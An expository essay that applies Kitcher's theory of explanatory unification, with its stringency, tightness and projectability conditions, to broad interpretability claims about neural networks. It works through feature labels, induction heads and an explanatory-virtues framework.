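# Spurious unification in broad explanations of neural networks, and the stringency conditions meant to rule it out

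## What unification is, and how a catch-all can pass for it

Explanatory unification is a theory in the philosophy of science about what makes an explanation good. It holds that science explains by deriving many different facts from a few argument patterns, used repeatedly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives two standard examples. Isaac Newton brought the motions of the planets and of objects on Earth under one theory, and James Clerk Maxwell did the same for electricity and magnetism. Philip Kitcher developed the best-known version in *Explanatory Unification* (1981) and *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World* (1989).

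Kitcher himself recognised a weakness in the theory. Some statements appear to cover many facts only because they would fit any facts at all. For example, "God willed it" applies equally to a drought and a flood. Philosophers call this spurious unification.

A similar problem comes up in research on neural networks, the systems behind current AI. Researchers describe parts of a network in short phrases, and sometimes propose that many different networks run the same algorithm. Commentators say that whole models only do "pattern matching". These statements all cover a great deal, and a reader has to work out whether that is because networks really are organised that way or because the words would fit whatever a network did. Kitcher wrote about physics, chemistry and biology, so applying his theory to neural networks extends it beyond its original subject.

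### Hempel's account and the causal alternative

Kitcher offered unification as a rival to the covering-law account of explanation, which Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim set out in 1948. Hempel treated an explanation as an argument whose conclusion describes the thing to explain and whose premises include at least one law of nature that the argument needs. For example, an astronomer can explain where Mars is on a given night by deducing its position from Newton's laws, the masses of Mars and the Sun, and their positions and velocities at some earlier time. On Hempel's view, this deduction explains the position because it shows that the position was to be expected.

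Some arguments of this form explain nothing, and Kitcher goes through the well-known cases. Given the height of a flagpole, the elevation of the sun and the laws of optics, one can deduce the length of the pole's shadow, and the deduction seems to explain the shadow. One can also deduce the pole's height from the length of its shadow, but nobody thinks the shadow explains the height. In another case, a magician casts a spell over some table salt. All hexed salt dissolves in water, so one can deduce that this sample dissolved when put in water, although the spell had nothing to do with it. Hempel also never found a satisfactory way to tell laws from generalisations that merely happen to be true, such as "all members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 are bald", one of his own examples.

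Causal accounts, which owe most to the philosopher Wesley Salmon, can handle both the flagpole and the salt, because the pole causes the shadow and not the other way round, and the spell causes nothing. Kitcher accepts that this is attractive but argues that it leaves open which causes matter in a particular case. His example is the noble gases, which rarely form compounds. Chemists explain this by their full outermost electron shells, which leave little opportunity to transfer or share electrons. (Kitcher states the rule without exceptions, but chemists have made compounds of xenon and krypton.) Suppose that someone traced the complete causal history of every occasion on which a noble gas met another substance and did not react. Full shells would appear in all of these histories, but so would the fact that no bonds formed. We identify the shells as the mechanism by using a general theory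 of bonding, which also covers the elements that do combine. Kitcher concludes that we need an account of what makes a general theory explanatory before we can say which causes matter.

Kitcher even claims that our causal judgements derive from our efforts to unify. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Barnes (1992) objected that Newtonian mechanics works equally well in both directions of time. An astronomer can derive the planets' present motions from their future motions, using the same laws and the same kinds of premises used to predict them. The two sets of derivations look equally unified, yet we ordinarily regard only the predictions as explanatory. In *Explanation and determination*, Gijsbers (2011) argues more broadly that unification is neither necessary nor sufficient for explanation.

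That dispute matters less for judging claims about neural networks. Even if Gijsbers is right, a claim that one statement unifies many facts could be wrong, and Kitcher's theory gives a way to check it.

### Argument patterns

Michael Friedman had proposed in 1974 that we understand the world better when we reduce the number of facts we must accept without further explanation. Kitcher agreed with much of this but emphasized the form of the derivations, writing that science advances understanding by "using the same patterns of derivation again and again". His theory therefore needs an exact definition of a pattern.

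An argument pattern has three parts. The schematic argument is a sequence of sentences in which letters replace some of the words. For example, the sentence "Organisms homozygous for the sickling allele develop sickle-cell anemia" becomes "Organisms homozygous for A develop P". (An allele is a version of a gene, and a homozygous organism carries two copies of the same one.) The filling instructions specify what may replace each letter, which in this example is the name of an allele for A and the name of a trait for P. The classification specifies which lines are premises and how the other lines follow from them.

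*Kitcher and the Obsessive Unifier* (Roland, 2008) reproduces in full one of Kitcher's favourite toy examples, COMMON DESCENT, which explains why two groups of organisms share a trait. The table shows its five lines, with an example on the right using bats, whales and milk production.

| Line | Schematic sentence | Classification | With the letters filled in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CD1 | G and G′ are descended from a common ancestor G₀. | Premise | Bats and whales are descended from an early group of mammals. |
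| CD2 | G₀ members had F. | Premise | Those early mammals produced milk. |
| CD3 | F is heritable. | Premise | Offspring inherit the ability to produce milk. |
| CD4 | No factors intervened to modify F along the G₀–G and G₀–G′ sequences. | Premise | Nothing removed this ability on the way to bats or on the way to whales. |
| CD5 | Therefore, members of G and G′ have F. | Deduced from CD1–CD4 | Therefore, bats and whales produce milk. |

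The filling instructions for COMMON DESCENT are short. F must give way to the name of a trait, and G and G′ to the names of groups of organisms. (They do not mention G₀, which is presumably another group of organisms.)

An actual argument is an instance of a pattern if it has the same number of lines as the schematic argument, each line is obtained from the corresponding schematic line by following the filling instructions, and each line has the role the classification gives it. An argument with three premises is therefore not an instance of COMMON DESCENT, whatever its subject.

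Kitcher adds that the premises must belong to the set of statements that the scientific community accepts, which he labels K. He acknowledges that this requirement is an idealisation, but it means that COMMON DESCENT can fail. Bats and birds both have wings, and wings are heritable, but their last common ancestor had no wings. CD2 is therefore false in this case, and the pattern gives no acceptable derivation.

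### The three criteria of unifying power

Kitcher assesses explanations as a collection, whereas Hempel's account and the causal accounts assess them one at a time. He calls the set of derivations that best unifies K the explanatory store, and a derivation counts as an explanation because it belongs to this set.

Kitcher ranks the candidates by the unifying power of the patterns behind them. Patterns have more unifying power when they yield more distinct conclusions, when there are fewer of them, and when they are more stringent, meaning that their conditions are harder to satisfy.

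Kitcher deliberately gives no formula for combining these criteria. He does not say how many extra conclusions would make up for one more pattern, or for a looser one, and he accepts that for some possible sets of beliefs there may be no definite answer about which collection is best. Baron and Norton, in *Metaphysical Explanation*, compare a system that derives its conclusions from 20 patterns with one that derives the same conclusions from 15 less stringent patterns. The first does better on stringency and the second on number of patterns, so the criteria do not settle which is better overall. Kitcher's reply to such cases is that the criteria, though incomplete, are enough for the comparisons that arise with the beliefs scientists have actually held.

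The flagpole is meant to be such a comparison. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the argument, scientists already use a pattern that derives an object's dimensions from how it originated and what has happened to it since. This works for artifacts, mountains, stars and organisms. If we added a pattern that derives dimensions from shadows, we would have one more pattern and no new conclusions. If we replaced the old pattern with the shadow one, we would have the same number of patterns but lose many conclusions, because many objects do not cast a shadow from which we could derive all their dimensions. Unifying power falls in both cases, so deriving the pole's height from its shadow does not count as an explanation.

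Kitcher also requires anyone who adopts a pattern to accept every acceptable derivation that fits it. He considers it incoherent to accept an argument as explaining the path of Mars but deny that the parallel argument about Venus is an explanation. Descriptions of neural networks can be used just as selectively, since it is easy to apply a phrase to the cases that suggested it and ignore the others.

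### "God willed it"

An example in Kitcher's 1981 paper does extremely well on two of the three criteria. Baron and Norton give it as "God wills that F, therefore F". To be deductively valid, the argument also needs the premise that whatever God wills obtains, which Roland states in a related example. The filling instructions let any accepted statement replace F.

This system uses one pattern, the fewest that any system can use to derive anything. Its conclusions include every statement in K, so no system can derive more of K. By contrast, a biologist with three patterns (COMMON DESCENT, one for natural selection and one for the inheritance of traits) can derive nothing about planets or salt from them. If unifying power depended only on the number of patterns and the number of conclusions, "God willed it" would rank above biology and the rest of science.

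The pattern is defective even if all its premises are true. Kitcher's requirement that premises belong to K excludes the pattern for a community that rejects those premises, but not for a community of believers, whose K contains them. Even for believers, the pattern does not explain why salt dissolves in water and sand does not. If the sand had dissolved and the salt had not, they could have used the same argument with the two words exchanged.

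This is why Kitcher needs stringency as a third criterion. Baron and Norton treat the God pattern as the standard example of a pattern that isn't stringent. Gijsbers uses the term "catch-all patterns" for patterns from which one can derive almost anything, and assesses an even simpler example, in which each statement is derived from itself. This takes the fewest possible patterns and yields the most possible conclusions, but the pattern is not stringent at all, and Gijsbers concludes that it has little or no unifying power.

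That conclusion seems right, but the criteria alone don't establish it. Kitcher assigns them no weights, so his theory doesn't settle how much a lack of stringency should count against a perfect result on the other two. His 1981 paper also has a separate rule, the idle-vocabulary requirement, which rejects certain patterns outright when their wording doesn't constrain what one can derive.

A pattern can also be too stringent. If only one argument is an instance of it, it unifies nothing. Useful patterns lie between this extreme and the catch-all. Baron and Norton admit that the difference between genuine and spurious unification is "difficult to state exactly", but they suggest looking for similarity. In a genuine case, the conclusions have some feature in common, and similar premises lead to them in a similar way. The conclusions of COMMON DESCENT are all about traits that two related groups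 share, whereas those of the God pattern have nothing in common except that people accept them.

### Neurons, features and their labels

For a neural network, the facts that need unifying are about what the network does. Some concern its outputs, such as a chatbot's answers, and others concern the activity inside it.

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. When the network processes text, each neuron computes a number, its activation, from the numbers in earlier layers. Researchers first hoped to describe what each neuron responds to, but many neurons turned out to respond to several unrelated things, so much of the work now concerns features. A feature is a direction or unit in the network's activity that researchers treat as standing for one concept. A direction is a combination of neurons in fixed proportions, and the simplest case is a single neuron.

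The usual tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that researchers train on the activity of the first. Write x for the list of activations at some point in the text. The SAE approximates x as a sum:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here b is a constant, each d is a fixed direction, and each f measures how active the corresponding feature is at that point. The number of features n is usually much larger than the number of neurons in x. Training pushes the SAE to make the approximation accurate and "sparse", meaning that nearly all of the f values are zero at any given point.

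Training produces a direction and a record of when the feature is active, but no description of what the feature means, so someone has to add one afterwards. One SAE can have millions of features, so researchers usually leave this to a language model. They run a large amount of text through the network, collect the passages on which the feature was most active, and mark where the activity occurred. They then give these passages to the language model and ask for a short phrase that says what they have in common, which becomes the feature's label.

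In 2023 OpenAI used GPT-4 to label the neurons of an older model, GPT-2 XL. One neuron was strongly active on passages about Marvel superhero films, and GPT-4 labelled it "references to movies, characters, and entertainment". The label fits those passages, but it also fits a review of a romantic comedy, a discussion of the characters in *Middlemarch* and an advertisement for a circus. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic labelled a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet "Golden Gate Bridge". That feature is active on mentions of the bridge in several languages and on pictures of it. This label excludes nearly all text, and it would be wrong if the feature responded to suspension bridges in general.

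Vague labels are likely when a language model writes them from strongly activating passages alone. If a phrase is true of those passages, any broader phrase is too, so the passages provide no evidence against it. To rule out the broader phrase, the model would need passages about films and circuses that don't activate the neuron. Whether researchers then keep a vague label depends on how they score labels, and some scoring methods penalise breadth much more than others.

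Broad claims can also cover many networks at once, such as the claim that separately trained networks solve a task with the same algorithm. This claim can be precise, but it becomes loose if the person making it is completely free to decide which parts of each network correspond to which steps of the algorithm.

The loosest explanations are catch-all claims about a whole model, such as "the model does pattern matching". If the model gets a sum right, it matched the right pattern; if it gets the sum wrong, it matched a wrong one; and if it declines to answer, the question matched a kind it declines. Without an account of which patterns the model has and when it uses them, the claim works like "God willed it", a single argument pattern that can have any behaviour as its conclusion. The claim that the model answers addition problems only by recalling sums from its training text is much narrower.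 It rules out reliably correct answers to sums that never appeared there, and researchers can test whether the model gives such answers.

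## Writing the claim as a pattern and comparing its stringency

To judge a broad explanation, one must first write it as an argument pattern, with blanks, instructions for filling them, and inferences. A phrase such as "nouns" or "pattern matching" is not an argument, so nobody can tell what follows from it or what would count against it. One can then compare the pattern with a rival to see which is harder to satisfy. Kitcher's 1989 essay sets out conditions for this comparison.

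On his account, a pattern is a catch-all if it restricts neither the vocabulary nor the steps of the inference, and it has only one instance if it fixes every word and every step. Logicians' patterns, such as "All F are G; a is F; therefore a is G", lie in between, because they fix the steps but let almost any words replace the letters.

Explanations of neural networks can come close to either extreme. "Something in the network led to this output" fits every output of every network. The opposite extreme is a complete record of the calculations by which a network turned one input into one output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, call this record the "straightforward explanation". It is perfectly accurate but unifies nothing, because it treats each input separately.

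### Three labels for one feature

Suppose that a feature is active on "mother", "uncle" and "cousin", and that three people label it "kinship words", "nouns" and "any word". All three labels fit the same schematic argument:

| Line | Schematic sentence | Classification | With the letters filled in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The marked word in passage P is W. | Premise | The marked word in "my *mother* called" is "mother". |
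| 2 | The feature is active whenever the marked word is W. | Premise | The feature is active whenever the marked word is "mother". |
| 3 | Therefore, the feature is active at the marked word in P. | Deduced from 1 and 2 | Therefore, the feature is active at "mother" in "my *mother* called". |

P must be replaced by a passage with one word marked. The labels differ only in which words may replace W: a noun for a family relation, any noun, or any word.

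Kitcher's tightness condition, which he labels (T), compares patterns that have the same classification, one schematic sentence at a time. A sentence is tighter than another of the same logical form if each of its blanks allows only what the matching blank allows, and at least one allows less. A sentence is also tighter if it has a fixed word where the other has a blank. A pattern is more stringent if every sentence is at least as tight as its counterpart and at least one is tighter.

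For the three labels, the permitted replacements for W form nested sets:

{nouns for family relations} ⊂ {nouns} ⊂ {words}

The symbol ⊂ means that the set on the left lies inside the set on the right and is smaller. Lines 1 and 2 are therefore tightest under "kinship words" and loosest under "any word". Line 3 doesn't contain W, so it is equally tight under all three labels. So "kinship words" gives the most stringent pattern and "any word" the least stringent. This ranking depends on the exact filling instructions. If "kinship words" also covered the adjective "maternal", its set would no longer lie inside the set of nouns, and the condition would not rank those two labels.

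A more stringent label can still be false, so one also has to check the premises. Suppose the feature does not activate on "table". Line 2 is then false when "table" replaces W, and the "nouns" pattern gives no acceptable derivation for that word. Line 2 could be weakened to say that only nouns activate the feature. That is true, but line 3 no longer follows, because "mother" could be a noun that does not activate the feature. The argument therefore has either a false premise or an invalid inference, and Kitcher's theory permits neither. The label "nouns" alone hides this problem, which is one practical reason for writing the argument out.

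The weaker reading does support a different inference. If only nouns activate the feature, we can derive that it is inactive on "the" and "quickly". If only kinship words activate it, we can also derive that it is inactive on "table" and "kitchen". "Any word" excludes no words, so we can't derive that the feature is inactive on any of them.

### Comparing sets of patterns

Explanations usually involve several patterns, so Kitcher also needs a way to compare sets of them. Condition (C) covers the cases in which one set, U, is at least as good as another, V, in every respect. U must derive every conclusion that V derives. It must also be possible to pair each pattern in U with its own pattern in V that is no more stringent, which guarantees that U has no more patterns than V. U then has greater unifying power if it derives more conclusions, has fewer patterns, or contains a pattern that is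 more stringent than its partner.

Suppose the kinship feature is active on all nouns for family relations and on nothing else. Line 2 is then true only for those nouns, so "kinship words" leads to the same acceptable derivations as the broader labels "nouns" and "any word". Each label uses one pattern and yields the same conclusions, so "kinship words" has the greatest unifying power because it is the most stringent.

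Suppose instead that the feature is active on every noun. We can then derive its activity on "table" from the "nouns" pattern but not from the "kinship words" pattern. "Nouns" therefore has more conclusions but less stringency than "kinship words", so condition (C) does not rank them. Yet "nouns" is the better label, because it is correct about everything "kinship words" covers and about many other words.

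Kitcher knew that his criteria could conflict in this way. He formulated a principle, (O), according to which any two rival sets of patterns have a third that is at least as stringent as both, uses no more patterns than either, and derives everything that they derive. He labelled it (O) for optimism and wrote that he did not know whether it was true. The principle fails for this feature because the third set could contain only one pattern. If that pattern were at least as stringent as "kinship words", only nouns for family relations could replace W, so it could not derive the feature's activity on "table".

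The method therefore gives only a partial ordering, so some pairs of explanations remain unranked. It also cannot rank labels that merely overlap, such as "kinship words" and "words common in wills". To decide these cases, researchers have to count correct and incorrect predictions, as numerical scores for labels do.

### Spelling out the steps

Kitcher's step condition, (R), deals with explanations that are broad because they leave out how the network gets from its input to its output. Suppose two patterns share their premises and conclusion. In one, the conclusion follows by some unspecified principle of a general kind. The other adds intermediate lines and specifies how each one follows. The detailed pattern is more stringent if the routes it allows are a proper subset of those the vague one allows. Adding a line that excludes no routes, such as "the model processes the text", leaves an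 explanation exactly as stringent as before.

Induction heads are an example from neural networks. Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An attention head is a component that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. It "attends" to a token when it gives the information at that position a large weight. An induction head is an attention head that helps a model repeat sequences. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A has just appeared again, the head makes B more likely as the next token.

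The table compares this account with the claim that the model continues the text by matching patterns.

| | "The model matches patterns" | Induction-head account |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | The text contains A followed by B, and A has just appeared again. | The same |
| First step | Left open | An earlier head has copied information about A into the position of B. |
| Second step | Left open | The induction head compares the current token with the information at each earlier position about the token before it, and attends to B, where the two match. |
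| Third step | Left open | The induction head raises the score of the token it attends to. |
| Conclusion | The model becomes more likely to predict B. | The same |

The mechanism needs at least two layers. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that B and the second A share no information at the start, so an earlier layer has to put information about A at B's position before a later layer can find it.

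Any model that follows these three steps is matching patterns in the ordinary sense, but a model can also match patterns in other ways. For example, it might predict "Francisco" after "San" because the pair was common in its training text, even if "San Francisco" has not yet appeared in the current text. The induction-head account rules out that method for the predictions it covers, so it is more stringent under the step condition.

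The induction-head account also has consequences that researchers can check, including mistakes the model should make. In the opening of the first Harry Potter novel, "Dursley" follows "Mrs" twice before the words "Mrs Potter" appear, so a model that relies on induction heads should wrongly predict "Dursley" again. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) found in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that as induction heads formed during training, the model became worse at predicting "Potter" at that point and better at completing "Dursleys", which occurs several times. They present this as anecdotal evidence, and it comes from one passage. Still, an improvement on "Potter" would have counted against the induction-head account, whereas "the model matches patterns" would have fitted either result.

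### The evidence for induction heads

Olsson and colleagues asked whether induction heads account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to predict better by using earlier text. They measured in-context learning as the difference in loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts) between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. They studied 34 models during training. In models with more than one layer, the difference rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of information) in a short period early in training, and induction heads appeared in the same period. Neither change occurred in one-layer models.

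Two things that happen together may have a common cause, so they also intervened. An attention head finds its target by comparing a "query" from the current position with a "key" from each position in the text. The researchers changed the models so that each key could include information from the token before:

new kⱼ = s·kⱼ + (1 − s)·kⱼ₋₁

Here kⱼ is the key at position j, and training sets s between 0 and 1. The change performs the earlier head's function, so even a single layer should be able to perform induction. With this change, in-context learning developed in one-layer models, and it developed earlier in deeper ones.

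They also removed individual heads from trained models. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning depended on the induction heads. This is strong evidence, but they had no such experiments for their largest models, where the evidence was mainly correlational.

Later work has confirmed that the heads exist and narrowed what they explain. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports induction scores from 0.869 to 0.978 in all eight small open models tested, compared with about 0.011 for a random head. Other components matter too. In the 70-million-parameter model, removing the best induction head changed the score on a copying task by 1.41, while removing the block of ordinary neurons in the same layer changed it by 2.16. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models, although they still retrieve tokens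 by matching repeated sequences.

The largest correction concerns the meaning of "in-context learning". Many researchers use the term for few-shot learning, in which a model learns a task from a few examples in its prompt. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) tested both meanings on 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. It compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task that the examples illustrate, such as giving the opposite of a word.

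Few-shot accuracy depended mainly on the function-vector heads. When Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads but kept the strongest function-vector heads, models with more than a billion parameters lost about as much accuracy as when they removed random heads. On the measure that Olsson and colleagues used, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the gap shrank with size. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports the same division in three further models.

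In Kitcher's terms, "in-context learning" was a blank with two different filling instructions. From the induction-head account, we can derive that models predict better late in a text, but not, at least in larger models, that they can learn a task from ten examples. Because both abilities had the same name, it was easy to assume that evidence for one was evidence for the other.

### How a precise account becomes loose

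The induction-head account is stringent when it is limited to cases where B follows an exact repetition of A. Olsson and colleagues also proposed a "fuzzy" version, in which the earlier tokens only have to be similar to A and B "in some space". They had found heads that met the strict definition, because they copied random tokens, but also did other things. One helped to translate between English, French and German. Another worked on made-up lines such as "April frog: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", in which the number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. This head placed about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right type.

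These are real findings, but the fuzzy version does worse on the tightness condition because more pairs of tokens can fill the blanks. If nobody specifies the space in which similarity is measured, almost any pair can, since any two words are similar in some respect ("frog" and "cherry" are both English nouns). The account then moves back towards the claim that "the model matches patterns".

Researchers can avoid this by saying exactly what kind of similarity counts. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) does so for partial matches between stretches of text. When the attention weights are large, the circuit counts only what followed exact matches of a given length, but when they are smaller, it also partly counts what followed shorter matches. The attention weights determine the blend, so the account allows some inexact matches but not all.

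The steps can also vary. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence in GPT-2 of another way to build an induction head. An earlier head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and copies its position, and the induction head then moves one place forward. This produces the same behaviour but doesn't match the steps in the table above. Both kinds of model can be covered by two detailed patterns or by one pattern that specifies only the behaviour. Using two increases the number of patterns, while using one reduces stringency, so condition (C) doesn't settle which is better.

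The tightness and step conditions can also favour different patterns. The full induction-head account specifies the steps in more detail than the bare claim that a model repeats whatever followed the last mention of a person's name. But its blanks are less tightly restricted, because it applies to any token. Kitcher offers no general way to weigh the two conditions against each other.

### Two patterns disguised as one

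Counting patterns only makes sense if people can't merge them at will. Kitcher saw that they could, and asked whether this left his principles "toothless".

Kitcher's example is again the hexed salt. Chemists derive the fact that salt dissolves from the molecular structure of salt and water, and the same pattern covers hexed and unhexed salt. Suppose someone explains the hexed samples by the spell and the rest by chemistry. They should need an extra pattern, but they can avoid it by introducing the predicate "x is either hexed, or is unhexed and has molecular structure NaCl", which is true of all table salt. For hexed samples, they derive that the salt dissolves from the premise that all hexed salt does. For unhexed samples, they derive it by chemistry. In form, this is one pattern, and it yields every conclusion about salt that the chemists' pattern yields. Kitcher calls this gerrymandering.

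He responds by requiring every predicate in the schematic sentences, the filling instructions and the classification to be projectable. A predicate is projectable, in the philosopher Nelson Goodman's sense, if observed instances of it support predictions about new ones. If a pattern uses a predicate that isn't projectable, we must break the pattern into ones that use only projectable predicates, and count those instead. The believer in spells then has two patterns, one more than the chemists.

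Kitcher tests whether an "either A or B" predicate is artificial by considering what would confirm a generalisation about it. Suppose all A's are C and all B's are D, and the two facts are unrelated. We could combine them as "everything that is A or B is C or D". But if we examined a thousand A's and found that they were all C, we would learn nothing about the B's, so we would not have confirmed the combined statement.

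The same restriction protects Kitcher's treatment of the flagpole. The shadow pattern seemed to fail because many objects cast no shadow. An opponent could reply that an unlit tower is still disposed to cast one if somebody lights it. A pane of glass would cast a shadow if somebody coated it with something opaque, and an embryo's gut would too if somebody unrolled it and shone a light on it. For a DNA molecule, the opponent would have to talk about coating and irradiating it and recording the pattern on a special surface. There might be some such disposition for every object whose size scientists can explain. Kitcher is willing to grant this, but the property the objects share is now a long list of dispositions joined by "or", so he counts the result as many patterns.

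Labels for neurons and features often have this form. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues described a neuron in an image-recognition network that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The label "cats or the fronts of cars" is accurate and fairly precise, but seeing the neuron respond to a thousand cats would give no reason to expect it to respond to cars. By Kitcher's rule the label is two patterns, so it should count twice in any tally of the labels needed to describe a network.

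Avoiding the "or" with a broader phrase, such as "familiar objects", makes the label worse. The broader label covers chairs and teapots as well as cats and cars, so it is less stringent under the tightness condition. It is also false, because the neuron doesn't respond to teapots, whereas the either-or label describes the neuron correctly.

### What counts as one kind inside a network

It is less clear who should decide which predicates are projectable when the subject is a network. For Kitcher, the standard is the language that scientists use at the time, and that language can change for good reasons. Before Maxwell, light and electromagnetic effects seemed to have nothing in common. Maxwell brought them both under "transverse wave propagated with velocity c", a predicate that physicists already regarded as projectable. By contrast, someone who wants to treat "hexed or NaCl" as a single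 kind would have to answer the existing reasons for thinking that evidence about one half doesn't support conclusions about the other. Kitcher defines a predicate as correctly projectable if scientists would still count it as projectable in the limit of rational inquiry.

That definition doesn't help a researcher who has to label a feature now. Ordinary language may be a poor substitute, because a network may have learned to group things differently from the way we do. It seems better to apply Kitcher's test to the network itself, by checking whether what we learn about one half of a description holds for the other half.

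Experiments on copying show that the answer can differ from what ordinary language suggests, in both directions. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) found that four models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters use two sets of heads for what sounds like one activity, repeating earlier text. Token induction heads copy one token at a time. Concept induction heads attend to the end of a word that spans several tokens and copy the whole word. The rankings of heads for the two kinds of copying had little overlap.

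They then disabled each set of heads by replacing its activity with an average. Without the strongest token heads, Llama-2-7b could no longer copy nonsense, but it could still translate a list of words. Without the concept heads, it got worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms, but copied nonsense as well as before. It could copy ordinary English words in both cases, since either set of heads was enough. The model also began to paraphrase when 32 token heads were disabled. When asked to repeat "my comments to his lines", it wrote "my comments on his lines". Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b gave similar results, but those for Pythia-6.9b were less clear.

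So "repeating earlier text" covers two mechanisms, and evidence about how models copy nonsense is only weak evidence about how they copy meaning. By contrast, the three tasks in "gives a synonym, an antonym or a translation" all depend on the concept heads, even though the phrase looks like an either-or list in English. Feucht and colleagues also found that these heads' outputs represent words independently of language. This is good evidence that the list describes one kind of operation in these models.

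Yin and Steinhardt used a similar test on an either-or description of single heads. Many function-vector heads behave like induction heads early in training, so they might combine induction with another mechanism. If their importance came from this combination, function-vector heads with little sign of induction should be less important. But removing those heads still substantially damaged few-shot learning, which counts against the idea.

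The test is harder to apply when the two halves activate the same neuron or feature. The neuron for cats and cars passes on the same kind of signal in both cases, so in a narrow sense the next layer receives one thing. But that layer also receives signals from many other neurons, some of which differ between cats and cars. To find out whether the network groups the two together, researchers have to look at later effects, for example by changing the neuron's activity on pictures of cats and on pictures of cars and comparing how the output changes. The answer may differ between the neuron and the network as a whole, so anyone claiming that a label names a single kind should specify which of them they mean.

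### Unification as one virtue among several

Ayonrinde, of the UK AI Security Institute, and Jaburi have proposed a different way to compare explanations of networks. Their explanatory virtues framework combines several accounts from the philosophy of science, and they define many of the virtues by formulas. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite Kitcher on unification, but their measure of it is not his. For an explanation E and observations x₁ to xₙ, it is:

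Unification(E) = expected value of log [ P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) / ( P(x₁ | E) × … × P(xₙ | E) ) ]

The top of the fraction is the probability that E gives to all the observations together. The bottom is what that probability would be if the observations were independent. An explanation therefore scores well if it implies that the observations are connected.

Suppose a text contains two invented words, and we check whether a model can repeat each one. One explanation is that a single head handles both words and has a 1/2 chance of working. The model then repeats both words or neither, each with probability 1/2. If the results were independent, each of these outcomes would have probability 1/4. The ratio of the two probabilities is 2, so the explanation scores 1 bit with base-2 logarithms. If separate heads handle the two words, and each works half the time regardless of the other, the ratio is always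 1 and the score is zero. A catch-all explanation that treats all four outcomes as equally likely also scores zero.

The formula usefully penalises a catch-all without any judgement about vocabulary, but it doesn't exclude gerrymandering. Suppose somebody claims that a model repeats an invented word if and only if it gets an unrelated sum right, and that each outcome has an even chance. This claim also scores 1 bit, although nothing connects the two outcomes. The formula measures how strongly an explanation ties observations together, and we need other virtues to judge whether the tie is reasonable.

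One of these is being hard to vary, an idea from the physicist David Deutsch. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count an explanation as hard to vary if small changes to it can't increase the following quantity:

hv(E) = log (accuracy of E) − (complexity of E)

Accuracy here is the probability that E assigns to the data already observed. The formula specifies how much the fit must improve to justify a more complicated explanation, which Kitcher left unspecified. Adding "or the fronts of cars" to "cats" makes the label more complex, so the addition is worthwhile only if the improvement in fit outweighs the added complexity. For the feature that is active on every noun, the formula ranks "nouns" above "kinship words" because the two labels are about equally complex and "nouns" fits the data much better.

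However, an explanation's complexity depends on the language it is written in. If researchers invented the word "catcar" for cats and the fronts of cars, the either-or label would become a single short word. One of the framework's measures of simplicity is an explanation's length given a background theory, so we still have to decide which words that theory can legitimately include, which is Kitcher's problem about projectable predicates again.

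The framework doesn't produce a complete ranking either. Its virtues can conflict, as accuracy and simplicity often do, and researchers may weigh them according to their purposes. It does treat simplicity, fruitfulness (success with new data) and being hard to vary as the most important. It rates both sparse autoencoders and circuit analysis poorly on unification, because researchers usually explain each piece of behaviour separately. It makes an exception for induction heads, which it describes as reused for many tasks. The 2025 experiments support a narrower claim about reuse. In larger models, token induction heads matter for verbatim copying and for predictions late in a text, but much less for translating a list of words or learning a new task from examples.

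## Checking whether the claim's own words do any work

A pattern can be stringent and still explain nothing if all the restrictions come from its filling instructions rather than from the words of the claim. Judging a broad explanation therefore also requires checking whether its wording makes any difference.

### Deriving each fact from itself

The pattern that derives every accepted statement from itself does badly on stringency, but it is easy to make self-derivations more stringent. Gijsbers sets out a method that Kitcher himself had noticed in 1981:

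1. Take any good pattern, such as COMMON DESCENT, and list all the conclusions that scientists can derive with it.
2. Write a new pattern, "p, therefore p", with the instruction that p must be a sentence on this list.
3. Do the same for every other pattern that scientists use.

The new set has as many patterns as the old one and yields the same conclusions. It is also at least as stringent. Each conclusion on a list comes from a different way of filling in the old pattern's letters, so the old pattern allows at least as many substitutions as the new one. By all three of Kitcher's criteria, the new set is as good as the whole of science, yet it explains every fact by that same fact. Gijsbers thinks this defeats the theory unless Kitcher can rule out such sets.

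The 1989 conditions do not rule out a two-line self-derivation. The tightness condition compares only patterns with the same classification, and the self-derivation is classified differently from the five-line pattern COMMON DESCENT. The conditions therefore give no reason to rank COMMON DESCENT higher.

Researchers could do the same with a neural network. They could record every passage in which the kinship feature was active, and then derive its activity in each passage from the record. This would account for every recorded activation that the label "kinship words" accounts for, with no mistakes. But the label also implies that the feature will be active on "niece", which they can't derive from the record if that word isn't in it.

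### The idle-vocabulary requirement

Kitcher responded in 1981 with the idle-vocabulary requirement, which Gijsbers quotes in full. We apply it by loosening a pattern's filling instructions to allow any expression of the same grammatical type, such as any sentence in place of a letter that stands for a sentence. If the loosened pattern could yield any sentence at all, the original pattern's unification is spurious.

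Kitcher's reason is that the nonlogical vocabulary in such a pattern "is idling". This vocabulary consists of the words that give an argument its subject matter, rather than words such as "if" and "not". If the nonlogical words do not limit what one can derive, any limits come from the filling instructions, and someone could just as easily have written different ones.

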